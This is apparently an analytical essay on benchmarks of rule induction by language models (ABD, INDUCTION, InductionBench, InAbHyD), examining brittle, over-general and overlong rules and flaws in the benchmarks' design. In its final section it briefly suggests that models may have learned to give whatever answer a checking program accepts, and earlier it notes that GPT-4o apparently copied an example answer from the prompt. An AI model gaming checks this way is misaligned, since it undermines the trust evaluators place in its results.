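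A two-letter alphabet has 14 strings of one to three letters, and together they contain every possible window. Anyone who sees what the rule does to all 14 can work out what it does to a string of any length. Earlier researchers had proved that an algorithm can do this efficiently for all three types.

This works only because Hua and colleagues tell the model the type of rule, the size of the window and the alphabet. Without that information, a grue-like rule such as "change b to a after 'ba', but only in strings of up to three letters" would also fit the examples. Within those limits, exactly one way of rewriting strings fits all the examples, so a model that meets both conditions must have the right rule rather than a brittle one.

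The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini and o3-mini. They had to write the shortest possible list of instructions, each giving a context, a letter and its replacement. Hua and colleagues used ten random rules for each setting and scored the answers mainly on how many of the correct instructions the model found and whether its list reproduced every example in the prompt.

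In the easier settings, with k = 2, o3-mini reproduced all the examples for at least seven rules out of ten. In a harder setting, with k = 4, four letters, and three instructions per rule, the models received twice as many examples as they needed, about 680 for the simplest type. Five of the six models never reproduced all the examples. o3-mini did so for one rule in ten for two of the types and three in ten for the third, although it found between 63% and 73% of the individual instructions. Strict scoring also affects these results, because one missing or extra instruction makes the whole list wrong.

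The average share of rules for which a model reproduced every example fell almost to zero when the prompt contained four or five times as many examples as necessary. Repeating the same examples to make the prompt longer lowered the share much less, so length was not the main cause. The extra examples probably did not just make the test harder to pass either, because a list that stays within the window and reproduces the necessary examples will also reproduce the extra ones.

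These results answer only part of the objection. The models in *InductionBench* failed to fit the examples they were given, while the models in *ABD* fit the examples and then failed on new ones. The *InductionBench* models are also older, from 2024 and early 2025. A year later, the four strongest models in *ABD* found a rule that fit all the training worlds in more than 95% of problems. But *InductionBench* does show that a model can have enough data and still not find the right rule. More training worlds would remove more of the bad rules from the version space, but the model would still have to find a good one.

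*ABD* cannot show how much adding training worlds would help. Its three kinds of problem average 9.0, 8.3 and 6.0 training worlds, but they also differ in what counts as a valid rule, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the number of worlds. A direct test would give the same model the same problem with 9, 30 and 100 training worlds, and record how often rules that fit every training world also hold on held-out worlds.

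## Brittle, over-general and over-complicated rules told apart

Rules that fit every training world can have different faults, and a test that detects one fault may miss the others.

- A rule is *brittle* if it is valid in every training world and invalid in at least one holdout world.
- A rule is *over-general* if it is valid but exempts more objects than necessary. The gap measures the excess, and Batzoglou calls its growth from training to holdout worlds *parsimony inflation*.
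- A rule is *over-complicated* if its formula is much longer than the pattern requires.

A formula's length is its number of nodes, where each connective, quantifier, predicate and variable counts as one. The formula ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) has eight: ∃, y, ∧, R, x, y, P and y. No exact number of nodes makes a formula too long, so Batzoglou's benchmarks compare its length with that of the planted rule.

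Brittleness and over-generality depend only on which objects a rule marks. Two formulas that mark the same objects in every world are equally brittle and equally over-general, even if one is ten times as long.

### Two short rules for one problem

The *ABD* preprint describes a problem, ABD_PARTIAL_TH7_014, in which these faults occur separately. Its default is T2, under which an object with an R-arrow to an object with P normally has an S-arrow to an object with Q. Some of the R- and S-arrows are unknown. A rule is valid in a world if the default holds under at least one completion, which is a way of filling in the unknown facts. The program counts exemptions in the most favorable completion.

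Nine of the eleven models found a rule that was valid in all eight training worlds. Eight of these rules were brittle. The table shows one of the brittle rules, the one rule that was not brittle, and a made-up variation on that second rule.

| Exempt x if | Proposed by | Nodes | Exemptions in training | Of these, needless | Valid holdout worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬P(x) | Gemini 3 | 12 | 17 | 7 | 0 of 5 |
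| ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) | GPT-4o | 8 | 22 | 12 | 5 of 5 |
| ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ (P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)) | made up | 15 | 22 | 12 | 5 of 5 |

Gemini 3's rule exempts every object the default applies to, unless the object has P. No object with P needed an exemption in the training worlds, so this condition avoided five unnecessary exemptions. But in each of the five holdout worlds, at least one object with P needed an exemption that the rule didn't give. The rule is therefore brittle, although it is short and less over-general than GPT-4o's.

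GPT-4o's rule is the safe rule α = φ, which repeats the default's condition, so it is over-general and cannot be brittle. The made-up rule adds a condition that is true of every object, so it marks the same objects as GPT-4o's rule, and its only additional fault is that it is longer.

GPT-4o was one of the two weakest models in the benchmark and found a valid rule for only 23% of problems of this kind. On this problem, it did better than eight other models by copying part of the question. Gemini 3's rule failed in all five holdout worlds, which is also unusual. In the preprint's counts for this kind of problem, 174 of 583 brittle rules failed in three or more holdout worlds.

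### A rule that can never fail leaves the default idle

No rule for T2 can exempt fewer objects than GPT-4o's and still be valid in every possible world. *ABD* does not state this result, but it follows from *ABD*'s restriction that a rule for T2 may use P and R but not S or Q.

1. Take any permitted rule α, and suppose that in some world W it fails to mark an object a to which the default applies.
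2. Build a second world W′ with the same objects, the same P and the same R-arrows, but no S-arrows.
3. Whether the default applies to a depends only on P and R, and so does whether α marks a. In W′ the default therefore still applies to a, and α still does not mark it.
4. Since W′ has no S-arrows, a has no S-arrow to an object with Q. The default fails at a, so α is invalid in W′.

A rule that is valid in every possible world must therefore satisfy

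∀x (φ(x) → α(x))

in every world, where φ is the default's condition. The default then has nothing left to apply to.

The same argument works for T1 if we remove Q from every object, for T3 if we remove the R-arrows, and for T4 if we remove the S-arrows. It also works for T6, the default that an object with P normally has an R-arrow to something. T6 appears only in the third kind of problem.

T5 is slightly different. Its conclusion is that x has no S-arrow to an object without Q, and a rule may mention S but not Q. An object without S-arrows satisfies this conclusion regardless of which objects have Q, so a rule can safely leave it out. An object with an S-arrow becomes an offender if we remove Q from every object. The smallest rule that is valid in every possible world is therefore

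φ(x) ∧ ∃z S(x, z)

T7 also appears only in the third kind of problem. Under T7, an object with P normally has R-arrows only to objects with Q. For the same reason as before, its smallest always-valid rule is P(x) ∧ ∃y R(x, y). In both cases the default still applies to some objects, but only to those that could not have violated it.

### What a cheaper rule bets on

Logic alone cannot support a rule that exempts fewer objects than these. Such a rule has to rely on which worlds the generator produces.

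The generator would not produce the world W′ from the proof, because it always draws at least one S-arrow. But deleting only a's S-arrows to objects with Q is enough to break the rule, since this makes a an offender and affects no other object. Whether the generator could produce this world depends mostly on the planted rule, because the generator rejects any world in which the planted rule is invalid. An object can be an offender in the next world only if the planted rule marks it.

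A rule for T2 is therefore safe in all generated worlds if it marks every object that the planted rule marks and to which the default applies. A rule that exempts fewer objects than φ relies on the planted rule leaving out the same ones. Gemini 3's rule failed in this way on objects with P. The model has to choose which objects to exempt without seeing the planted rule, and its only evidence is one or two offenders per training world.

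### Excess that the rule did not cause

A rule's gap can grow in holdout worlds even if the rule was not fitted to the training worlds. GPT-4o's rule made 2.75 exemptions per training world and 4.6 per holdout world. No world in this problem has more than eleven objects, and at most a fifth of them are offenders, so the lowest possible number of exemptions per world is at most 2. The rule's gap was therefore at least 2.6 in the holdout worlds, compared with 1.5 in training.

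Opus 4.6 used the same formula in the fully observed problem where Gemini 3's exactly-one-neighbor rule failed, and the formula's exemptions again rose, this time from 3.4 to 5.0 per world.

*ABD* treats this growth as a sign that models overfit the training worlds. Overfitting cannot fully explain a formula that a model could have written without looking at any world. In these two problems, the default applied to more objects in the holdout worlds. This may be because models fall back on the default's condition when it happens to have a low cost in training, or because the two sets of worlds differ. The preprint shows that the two sets have similar planted-rule costs and lowest possible costs, but it does not compare the number of objects to which the default applies. Two problems that Batzoglou picked as illustrations are not enough to decide between these explanations.

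The frequency of parsimony inflation depends on the threshold used to define it. *ABD* calls it the main failure in fully observed problems, where the gap of a surviving rule typically grows by more than one exemption per world. But the preprint's table of failures counts a rule as inflated only if its gap grows by more than two. By that count, there are 292 inflated rules and 357 brittle ones in the fully observed problems. GPT-5.4 wrote almost a third of the brittle ones.

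### Longer formulas break more often

Batzoglou compared formulas written for the same problem to see whether length matters. The comparison covers 494 problems for which some models gave a valid formula no longer than the planted rule and others gave a longer one. It excludes formulas identical to the planted rule and averages within each problem first, so that easy problems with many valid answers do not dominate. *ABD* reports the following results.

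| | No longer than the planted rule | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid in training, also valid in holdout | 85% | 28% |
| Growth in gap among surviving rules | +0.95 | +0.52 |
| Fully observed problems only: also valid in holdout | 91% | 35% |
| Fully observed problems only: growth in gap | +1.47 | +0.58 |

Longer formulas broke far more often, but those that survived gained fewer needless exemptions.

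The pattern is clearest for GPT-5.4. In the fully observed problems, 100% of its valid formulas with fewer than 15 nodes survived, compared with 77% of those with 15 to 29 nodes and 15% of longer ones. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 97%, 65% and 17%. Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast are exceptions, with 100% and 89% of their longest formulas surviving, but their valid formulas averaged about 13 nodes, so few can have had 30 or more.

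GPT-5.4's valid formulas in these problems averaged 106 nodes. Rules are not allowed to name objects, but a formula this long can describe offenders almost one by one by joining many precise descriptions with "or". Nine training worlds contain only about eleven offenders, so such a list is feasible. It also follows the prompt, which ranks fewer exemptions above a shorter formula.

These results do not show that brevity makes formulas last longer. The default's condition has eight nodes in T1 to T5, while every planted rule in the fully observed problems has at least ten. A rule that only repeats the condition therefore always falls in the "no longer" column, and it always survives. The short GPT-5.4 formulas that all survived also had the largest growth in gap of any group, at 1.9 exemptions per world, which is what we would expect if many of them were the default's condition. *ABD* does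 not report how many were. With them included, the 85% measures a mixture of brevity and over-generality.

### Counting only the survivors

Most of GPT-5.4's rules broke, even though its gap grew the least of all eleven models, by 0.56 exemptions per world compared with 0.94 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Judged by that growth alone, GPT-5.4's rules would seem to carry over best.

An invalid rule has no gap, so Batzoglou can calculate the growth in gap only for rules that are valid in both the training and holdout worlds. Of GPT-5.4's 509 rules that were valid in training and had holdout worlds to test them, 145 stayed valid, and the average of 0.56 leaves out the other 364. For Grok 4.1 Fast, 440 of 511 stayed valid, so its average includes most of its rules. *ABD* warns against reading a small growth in gap as good generalization.

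The rules that stayed valid in the holdout worlds are not a typical sample either. GPT-5.4's holdout gap averaged 1.37, and subtracting the growth of 0.56 puts the training gap of these rules at about 0.81. This is approximate because a few rules were valid in holdout but not in training. The average training gap over all of GPT-5.4's valid rules was 0.42, about half as large, so the rules that stayed valid allowed more exemptions than average. The tight rules for which GPT-5.4 stands out are mostly the ones that failed in holdout.

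### A task with no safe answer

*INDUCTION*, the companion benchmark, is a better test of length because it removes the option of exempting everything. A formula must be true of exactly the objects labeled yes, so marking an extra object is as wrong as missing one. An over-general formula therefore fails on the training examples, leaving only brittleness and excess length to explain failures on new ones.

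For the fully observed version of this task, Batzoglou built 375 problems, each with four to ten worlds. The generator picks a planted formula from a bounded library and labels the objects with it. It keeps a list of about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if that world eliminates at least one rival that fit all the earlier worlds. It also discards problems that a formula without quantifiers could solve.

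Each problem has five holdout worlds, which the generator draws at random and labels with the planted formula. The score is the share of these worlds in which the model's formula gets every label right. A formula that succeeds in four of the five gets 80%, whereas *ABD* would count it as a failure.

The table covers formulas that fit every training world. "Near the planted length" means at most one node longer than the planted formula.

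| Model | Near the planted length | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.6% | 73.3% |

In one of the easier problems, the planted formula has 15 nodes:

∀y (S(x, y) → ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ Q(z)))

In one problem, the planted formula is true of x when every S-arrow from x leads to an object that itself has an S-arrow to an object with Q. GPT-5.4 found this formula. GPT-5.2 fit the same worlds with a 70-node formula that included a condition absent from the planted one, that x has no S-arrow to itself. In a harder problem, GPT-5.2 wrote a 370-node formula when 15 nodes would have been enough. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 fit almost the same share of all problems, 43.7% and 43.5%, but GPT-5.2 fit 24.3% of all problems with a formula over 25 nodes longer than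 the planted one, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.4.

Two things could exaggerate the differences in the table. Some of the short formulas are the planted formula itself, which always scores 100%. Models may also write long formulas mainly for hard problems, where any answer would do worse. Batzoglou addresses both by comparing different models' correct answers to the same problem and leaving out exact copies of the planted formula. Where a problem had both a compact and a bloated answer, the compact ones matched 86.9% of the holdout worlds and the bloated ones 12.5%. The compact answer did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%.

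This comparison uses formulas of very different lengths. Comparing the shortest and longest correct answers to each problem gives a smaller difference, 36.4 percentage points. In a regression that adjusts for the model and the problem, each additional node is associated with a drop of about 0.6 points.

### Short rules that do not carry over

*INDUCTION* also has a contrastive task, in which short formulas do badly too. A formula must match every label in seven or eight "yes" worlds and get at least one label wrong in each of two or three "no" worlds.

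Suppose the planted formula is "x has P and an R-arrow to something". The shortcut "x has P" also fits if every object with P in the yes worlds has an R-arrow. The generator can then add a no world that contains an object with P but no R-arrow, and label its objects by the shortcut. The program rejects the shortcut because it matches these labels exactly. The planted formula disagrees with the label on that one object, as a correct rule should in a no world.

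Models often satisfied these conditions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 79% of the 200 problems. But when Batzoglou tested the successful formulas on new yes worlds, GPT-5.4's formulas near the planted length matched only 12.1% of them, and its longer ones matched 1.9%. Even the best-performing short formulas, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched only 16.7%. Shorter formulas also did better within the same problem, where compact answers matched 6.4% and bloated ones 1.7%.

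The likely reason is that too many formulas fit the examples. The generator deliberately keeps two to four shortcuts that fit the yes worlds, so that the no worlds have something to rule out. But a no world rules out few formulas, because a formula needs to get only one object wrong to pass it.

In one problem with a planted formula of 18 nodes, GPT-5.2 answered "x has Q or an R-arrow to something" and Grok 4 answered "x has P or an R-arrow to something". Both formulas have eight nodes and count as correct under the task's rules. But an object that has Q and neither P nor an R-arrow satisfies only GPT-5.2's formula, so the two formulas cannot both be right in a world that contains such an object.

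### Do short rules win because the planted rules are short?

These benchmarks may reward brevity by design. The holdout labels in *INDUCTION* come from the planted formula, so a proposed formula succeeds by agreeing with the planted one. Batzoglou takes the planted formulas from a library of about 200 compact templates and acknowledges that this can introduce a bias. If the library had contained 300-node lists of special cases, a 15-node answer would have had little chance on new worlds. In *ABD*, the planted rule is also valid in every holdout world by construction.

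The objection is correct that the results are not evidence that patterns outside the benchmarks tend to be short. The 74-point difference between compact and bloated answers would probably shrink if the planted formulas were longer.

But even when the planted formulas are short, short answers succeed only if the examples rule out most of the alternatives. The planted formulas in the contrastive task have only 12 to 18 nodes, and short answers still failed there.

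Whether or not the planted rule is short, a short formula that fits deserves more trust because there are far fewer short formulas than long ones. The benchmark's language has 14 symbols (three connectives, two quantifiers, P, Q, R, S, the equals sign and four variables), so there are at most 14ⁿ formulas with n nodes. By the bound from the previous section, we need about 240 independent worlds to be 95% sure that every formula of up to eight nodes that fits them all has an error of at most 10%. For formulas of up to 66 nodes, GPT-5.4's average across all *ABD* problems, we need about 1,770.

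Nine worlds are again far too few for a guarantee, and they are weaker evidence for a long formula than for a short one. There are vastly more long formulas, so many more of them will fit by luck. If the planted rule were long, most short formulas would fail visibly in training, provided the training worlds were well chosen.

The advantage of short rules comes from having few candidates, not from brevity itself. A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary, as it did for "grue". Gemini 3's failed rule would be among the shortest in a language with a single symbol for "has exactly one P-neighbor".

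Neither benchmark breaks down its holdout results by the length of the planted rule. A direct test would plant rules of 15, 50 and 150 nodes and compare short and long answers at each length.

### Whether models choose the simplest explanation

Even if simpler rules are more likely to be right, a model has to find them. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models do, using problems in ordinary English. Its benchmark, InAbHyD, gives the model some observations and an incomplete family tree of concepts with invented names such as "wumpus". The model must propose hypotheses that explain the observations, and the intended answer is the set of facts missing from the tree.

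An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the intended hypotheses exactly. A third score measures simplicity. It is zero if the answer leaves an observation unexplained, and otherwise

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per intended hypothesis)

where a "use" is one appearance in the explanation of an observation. The score rewards hypotheses that each explain a lot.

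In an example with real animals, the intended hypotheses are "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals". Each is used three times, an average of 3. Another answer keeps the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", used twice, and "all squirrels are mammals", used once. It also adds "all cats are hairy", used once. This answer explains everything, but its five hypotheses are used only ten times in total, an average of 2. Its quality is the ratio of the two averages, 2/3 or about 0.67.

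Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on 100 problems per setting. When the tree had a single level and one hypothesis was missing, every model scored above 80% on both weak and strong correctness. Scores fell with taller trees and several missing hypotheses, and models often gave answers that explained every observation but were not the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and training on problems with checkable answers helped only moderately.

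InAbHyD does not score explanations on new observations, so it measures whether models find simple explanations, not whether those explanations would hold for new cases. Sun and Saparov assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The longer answer in the animal example would fail differently from a brittle rule. If the next animal were a hamster, "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" would still be true, but neither would explain why the hamster is hairy.

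## Rules that must hold whatever the missing facts are

In 405 of the 600 problems in *ABD*, the generator builds a complete world, hides some facts about R- and S-arrows, and lists them in the prompt as unknown. For example, the prompt may list as unknown whether there is an R-arrow from a to b. It always specifies which objects have P and Q.

A completion makes every unknown fact true or false, and a rule can be valid in one completion and invalid in another. Batzoglou handles this with two regimes. In the lenient one, ABD-Partial (243 problems), a rule is valid in a world if the default holds in at least one completion. In the strict one, ABD-Skeptical (162 problems), the default must hold in every completion.

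### One query for each regime

Let D(α) stand for the default with the rule α in place of Ab, and W[C] for the world W with its unknown facts filled in by the completion C. The two definitions differ in one quantifier:

- Lenient: α is valid in W if there is a C such that W[C] ⊨ D(α)
- Strict: α is valid in W if, for all C, W[C] ⊨ D(α)

Ten unknown facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 completions, and a single bad one makes a rule invalid in the strict regime. The solver Z3 does not have to list them. It treats each unknown fact as a variable that can be true or false, and one query per world is enough:

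- Lenient: can the known facts and D(α) be true together? The rule is valid if the answer is yes.
- Strict: can the known facts be true while D(α) is false? The rule is valid if the answer is no.

The number of exemptions counted against a rule also depends on the regime. In the lenient regime, it is the number in the most favorable completion in which the default holds, and in the strict regime, it is the number in the worst completion.

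The generator hides fewer facts in the strict regime, since otherwise few rules could pass. According to the *ABD* preprint, it hides about 5% of the possible R-facts and 5% to 8% of the possible S-facts, which comes to ten or more hidden facts in a world of ten objects. In the lenient regime, it hides 20% of R-facts and 10% of S-facts, or about 30 facts, which can be completed in about a billion ways. However, the lenient prompt printed in the preprint has only 15 unknown facts per world.

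In a given world, a rule that passes the strict test is valid in every completion, including the true one, so it also passes the test with all facts known. A rule that passes that test is valid in at least one completion, so it also passes the lenient test. The safe rule α = φ passes all three tests, because in each completion it exempts every object that the default applies to there.

### An offender with an unknown arrow

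The preprint works through a strict problem, abd_skeptical_v2_TH2_11, with five training worlds and default T1, under which an object with an R-arrow to an object with P normally has Q. Six models gave rules that were valid in all the training and holdout worlds, and three gave brittle ones. Opus 4.6 gave one of the six:

P(x) ∧ ∃y R(x, y) ∧ ∀z (R(x, z) → P(z))

An object is exempt if it has P, has at least one R-arrow, and has R-arrows only to objects with P. GPT-5.2 gave a brittle rule:

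∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y) ∧ ∀z (R(x, z) → z = y))

Here an object is exempt if it has exactly one R-arrow and that arrow leads to an object with P. In training, both rules exempted five objects, one per world, and no valid rule could have exempted fewer. The rules have 18 and 19 nodes, so the prompt's criteria separate them by only one node. GPT-5.2's rule failed in one of the five holdout worlds.

A small world shows how this can happen:

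- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: b, c, d
- Q: a, b, d
- R: (c, b)
- Unknown: whether R also contains (c, d)

The default applies only to c, which needs an exemption because it lacks Q. The first two rows of the table are the two completions of this world. The other two rows become possible if the arrow from c to a, which lacks P, is also unknown.

| R-arrows from c lead to | Does c need an exemption? | Exempt under Opus 4.6's rule | Exempt under GPT-5.2's rule |
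|---|---|---|---|
| b | yes | yes | yes |
| b, d | yes | yes | **no** |
| b, a | yes | **no** | **no** |
| b, a, d | yes | **no** | **no** |

Both rules pass the lenient test, since the first row is enough to pass it. If only the arrow to d is unknown, Opus 4.6's rule also passes the strict test, but GPT-5.2's rule fails it. If both arrows are unknown, both rules fail the strict test.

The "for all" part of Opus 4.6's rule makes it fail in the last two rows of the table, although Batzoglou credits that part with making the rule robust to unknown R-arrows. Without it, the rule could exempt objects that have P and an R-arrow to an object with P, which would cover c in all four rows. Opus 4.6's rule passed because no offender in the ten worlds could have had an R-arrow to an object without P. Its condition was less fragile than GPT-5.2's, which any second arrow breaks.

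In every row, c needs an exemption, and only the rule's treatment of c changes. For each of the seven defaults, one completion includes every offender found in any completion. For T1, it is the completion in which all the unknown R-arrows exist. For T2, it is the one in which all the unknown R-arrows exist and none of the unknown S-arrows do. A rule that used only P and Q would need checking only in that completion. But a rule that mentions R or S can mark different objects in different completions, and a precise condition such as "exactly one arrow" is especially likely to do so. In a world of ten objects, each object has ten possible R-arrows, counting one to itself. If the generator hides 5% of them at random, about 40% of objects have at least one unknown R-arrow (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

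### Results in the three regimes

The table gives the share of problems in which each model's rule was valid in all training worlds, then the share in which it was valid in all holdout worlds. The last column is the average growth in gap among rules valid in both sets of worlds. It leaves out GPT-4o and Hermes 4, which rarely found a valid rule.

| Model | Fully observed | Lenient | Strict | Growth in gap (same order) |
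|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100% → 87% | 98% → 51% | 99% → 49% | 1.34 / 0.92 / 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99% → 87% | 97% → 68% | 98% → 52% | 1.35 / 1.00 / 0.21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% → 88% | 95% → 85% | 96% → 69% | 1.27 / 1.14 / −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% → 85% | 96% → 85% | 96% → 70% | 1.42 / 1.11 / 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 54% | 92% → 68% | 100% → 61% | 1.49 / 1.02 / −0.02 |
| Grok 4 | 87% → 61% | 92% → 72% | 89% → 38% | 0.98 / 1.12 / 0.43 |
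| Gemini 3 | 77% → 60% | 65% → 40% | 93% → 52% | 1.21 / 0.98 / 0.11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60% → 58% | 73% → 66% | 83% → 71% | 1.45 / 1.16 / 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 18% | 86% → 25% | 94% → 33% | 0.68 / 0.96 / 0.04 |

Batzoglou concludes that the strict regime limits needless exemptions but makes it harder for rules to stay valid. On this reading, strict rules mostly fail by becoming invalid, while rules in the other two regimes mostly fail by exempting too much.

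The averages fit this reading, but some models fit it less well. Opus 4.6 lost 47 points in the lenient regime and 50 in the strict one, so its rules failed about as often in both. Grok 4.1 Fast fits better, with losses of 8, 10 and 27 points.

GPT-5.4 goes against the pattern. Of its rules that were valid in training, 23% stayed valid on holdout in the fully observed regime, 28% in the lenient regime and 35% in the strict regime. Its valid formulas averaged 106, 62 and 33 nodes, in the same order. A list of exact descriptions is hard to keep valid in a thousand completions, so the strict test may have rejected some of GPT-5.4's worst formulas during training.

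### Brittle rules outnumber inflated ones everywhere

The preprint's failure counts cover all three regimes. In these counts, a rule is inflated only if its gap grows by more than two. The percentages are shares of all rules that were valid in training.

| Regime | Valid in training | Brittle | Invalid in at least 3 of 5 holdout worlds | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | 1,466 | 357 (24%) | 121 (8%) | 292 (20%) |
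| Lenient | 1,908 | 583 (31%) | 174 (9%) | 183 (10%) |
| Strict | 1,396 | 571 (41%) | 332 (24%) | 73 (5%) |

Brittle rules outnumber inflated ones in all three regimes, which seems to contradict the claim that inflation is the main failure in two of them. Much of the discrepancy comes from the high threshold for counting a rule as inflated. With a threshold of one exemption, inflated rules could well outnumber brittle ones in the fully observed regime. The rise in brittleness from 24% to 41% does not depend on the threshold.

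The preprint's text gives 603 brittle rules in the lenient regime and 305 inflated ones in the fully observed regime, but its table gives 583 and 292. The table's counts of brittle rules (357, 583 and 571) are consistent with the rest of the data, because each equals the number of rules valid in training minus the number that stayed valid.

### Comparing the same defaults

The strict regime also contains a different mixture of problems. Defaults T6 and T7 appear only there, because Batzoglou added them to test how models handle unknown R-arrows. T1 accounts for 17% of the rules valid in training there, compared with 3% in the fully observed regime and 2% in the lenient one. For each default, adding up the preprint's counts over the eleven models gives the share of rules valid in training that stayed valid on holdout.

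| Default | Fully observed | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 76% | 79% | 41% |
| T2 | 81% | 71% | 73% |
| T3 | 77% | 74% | 61% |
| T4 | 66% | 57% | 61% |
| T5 | 81% | 83% | 71% |
| T6 | – | – | 34% |
| T7 | – | – | 67% |

For T2 and T4, rules survived slightly more often in the strict regime than in the lenient one. The strict regime looks worst on T1 and T6. Leaving out T6 and T7 lowers its share of brittle rules only from 41% to 39%. But if T1 to T5 had the same weights in every regime as in the fully observed one, the share of brittle rules would be 24% in the fully observed regime, 30% in the lenient regime and 34% in the strict regime. The mixture of defaults therefore accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between the fully observed and strict regimes, and for more than half of the difference between lenient and strict.

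Some of the rules that survived on T6 are probably the safe rule again. The strict prompt in the preprint gives `(P x)` as its example of a correctly formatted answer, with the explanation that exempting all objects with P ensures robustness. For T6 and T7, whose condition is that x has P, this example is the safe rule. GPT-4o probably copied it, since it had 12 surviving rules for T6, more than Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 combined, and an average training gap of 2.9.

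The mixture also affects the other half of Batzoglou's reading. DeepSeek-Reasoner's gap grew by an average of 1.42 in the fully observed regime and only 0.09 in the strict one, but the strict average combines increases and decreases. In the strict regime, the average gap was 1.6 higher on holdout than in training for T2 and 1.0 higher for T3, not far below the increases of 2.0 and 1.3 in the fully observed regime. For T5 it was 1.0 lower. These figures are rough because the training and holdout averages cover slightly different sets of rules. The preprint attributes the drop for T5 to lower worst-case costs in the holdout worlds, which is a feature of the worlds rather than of the rules. The gap still grew less in the strict regime on every shared default, so the model probably showed some restraint, but the overall average exaggerates it.

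### Fewer training worlds, and some near copies

Strict problems have 6.0 training worlds on average, compared with 9.0 in the fully observed regime and 8.3 in the lenient one. With fewer worlds, more bad rules pass by luck. A rule that is valid in 80% of worlds has a 13% chance of passing nine independent worlds and a 26% chance of passing six. This seems to affect the training scores. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking all found rules that were valid on the training worlds more often in the strict regime than in either of the others, even though the strict test is harder for any given world.

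The worlds are also denser. R-arrows connect 15% to 30% of the ordered pairs, up from 12% to 25%, and S-arrows connect 10% to 25%, up from 8% to 18%. At least 40% of the objects have P, compared with a minimum of 20% in the other regimes. A default such as T1 therefore applies to more objects before filtering. This raises the penalty for the safe rule and increases the incentive to propose a narrower, riskier one.

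A more serious problem appears in the printed strict prompt, which has five training worlds and default T4 (the preprint's caption labels it T6). Four of the five worlds are the same complete world with a different ten facts hidden each time. They have the same ten objects, the same two with P and the same two with Q, and their known arrows agree wherever they overlap. In all four, the only possible offender is the object a4. The five worlds therefore give a model little more evidence than two would.

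Repeated worlds are of some use in the strict regime, because hiding different facts tests a rule against different completions. But they do little to expose a coincidence in the facts that stay the same. For example, if a4 happens to have an R-arrow to itself, a rule based on that arrow gets nearly the same support four times. A rule valid in 80% of independent worlds would pass two of them 64% of the time.

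The duplication may come from the generator, which uses the solver Z3 to construct worlds that meet its constraints. A solver asked for another solution can return almost the same one. *ABD* does not report how often this happens, and the printed prompt may be unusual, because only 20% of the objects in each of its worlds have P, while the preprint gives a range of 40% to 60% for strict problems. Batzoglou has released the benchmark files in the concept-synth repository, so a program could compare the training worlds within each of the 162 strict problems. If near copies are common, much of the brittleness that *ABD* attributes to the strict test may come from showing models too few different worlds.

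## How language models arrive at brittle rules

Near copies among the training worlds make it easier for a bad rule to pass, and researchers have proposed several explanations for how a model comes up with such a rule in the first place. The model may pick up accidental patterns in the examples, or replace a condition on all of an object's neighbors with a condition on one of them. It may have learned in training to give any answer that a checking program accepts. Or it may test its guesses only on cases that it expects to fit. The evidence for these explanations comes from different tasks, and only the one about training is supported by an experiment that changed the suspected cause and kept everything else the same.

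### Accidental patterns

By definition, every brittle rule relies on an accidental pattern, one that holds in the training worlds but fails in a holdout world. The useful question is whether models favor some kinds of accidental pattern over others. The preprint of *ABD* sorts brittle rules by the quantifiers in their formulas.

| Quantifiers in the brittle rule | Fully observed | Lenient | Strict |
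|---|---|---|---|
| only "there is" | 126 | 215 | 225 |
| both "there is" and "for all" | 79 | 32 | 47 |
| only "for all" | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| none | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| other | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Of these 777 rules, 566 (73%) use only "there is". According to the preprint, this is because such a rule requires a neighbor of a certain kind, which the offenders in the training worlds happen to have. The S-arrow rule from the opening section failed this way when the next offender had no S-arrow.

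However, the table does not show that "there is" rules break more often than others, because *ABD* does not report how common they are among the rules that survived. They could be just as common there, since the default's condition, which is the safe rule, also has only "there is" in T1 to T5. In the three problems the preprint works through in detail, two of the three surviving rules have only "there is", compared with one of the three brittle rules.

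The table also covers only about half of the 1,511 brittle rules counted elsewhere in the preprint, with no explanation of how the rest differ. Depending on the missing rules, the true share of "there is" rules could be anywhere from 37% to 86%.

Sorting by quantifier is also a crude way to sort by meaning. "Every R-arrow from x leads to an object with P" means the same as "there is no R-arrow from x to an object without P", but the two would fall in different rows. The preprint's examples of what "there is" rules detect include an object with exactly one P-neighbor and an object with an arrow to itself. The first needs a "for all" or a negated "there is", and the second needs no quantifier.

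Some of the preprint's other explanations are guesses too. Needless exemptions grow most under default T2, and the preprint suggests this happens because models learn patterns in the S-arrows that do not generalize. But a rule for T2 is not allowed to mention S, so a model could learn such patterns only indirectly, through P and R.

Accidental patterns are therefore certainly involved, but the table gives little indication of why models settle on them. A lucky choice among many candidate rules would produce them, and so would a long formula that describes the offenders case by case.

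### Replacing "all" with "one"

Batzoglou's other benchmark, INDUCTION, points to a more specific error. Most of the evidence comes from a version of the task in which some facts are unknown, with 200 problems of three worlds each. A formula is valid if, in every world, at least one way of filling in the unknown facts makes it match all the labels.

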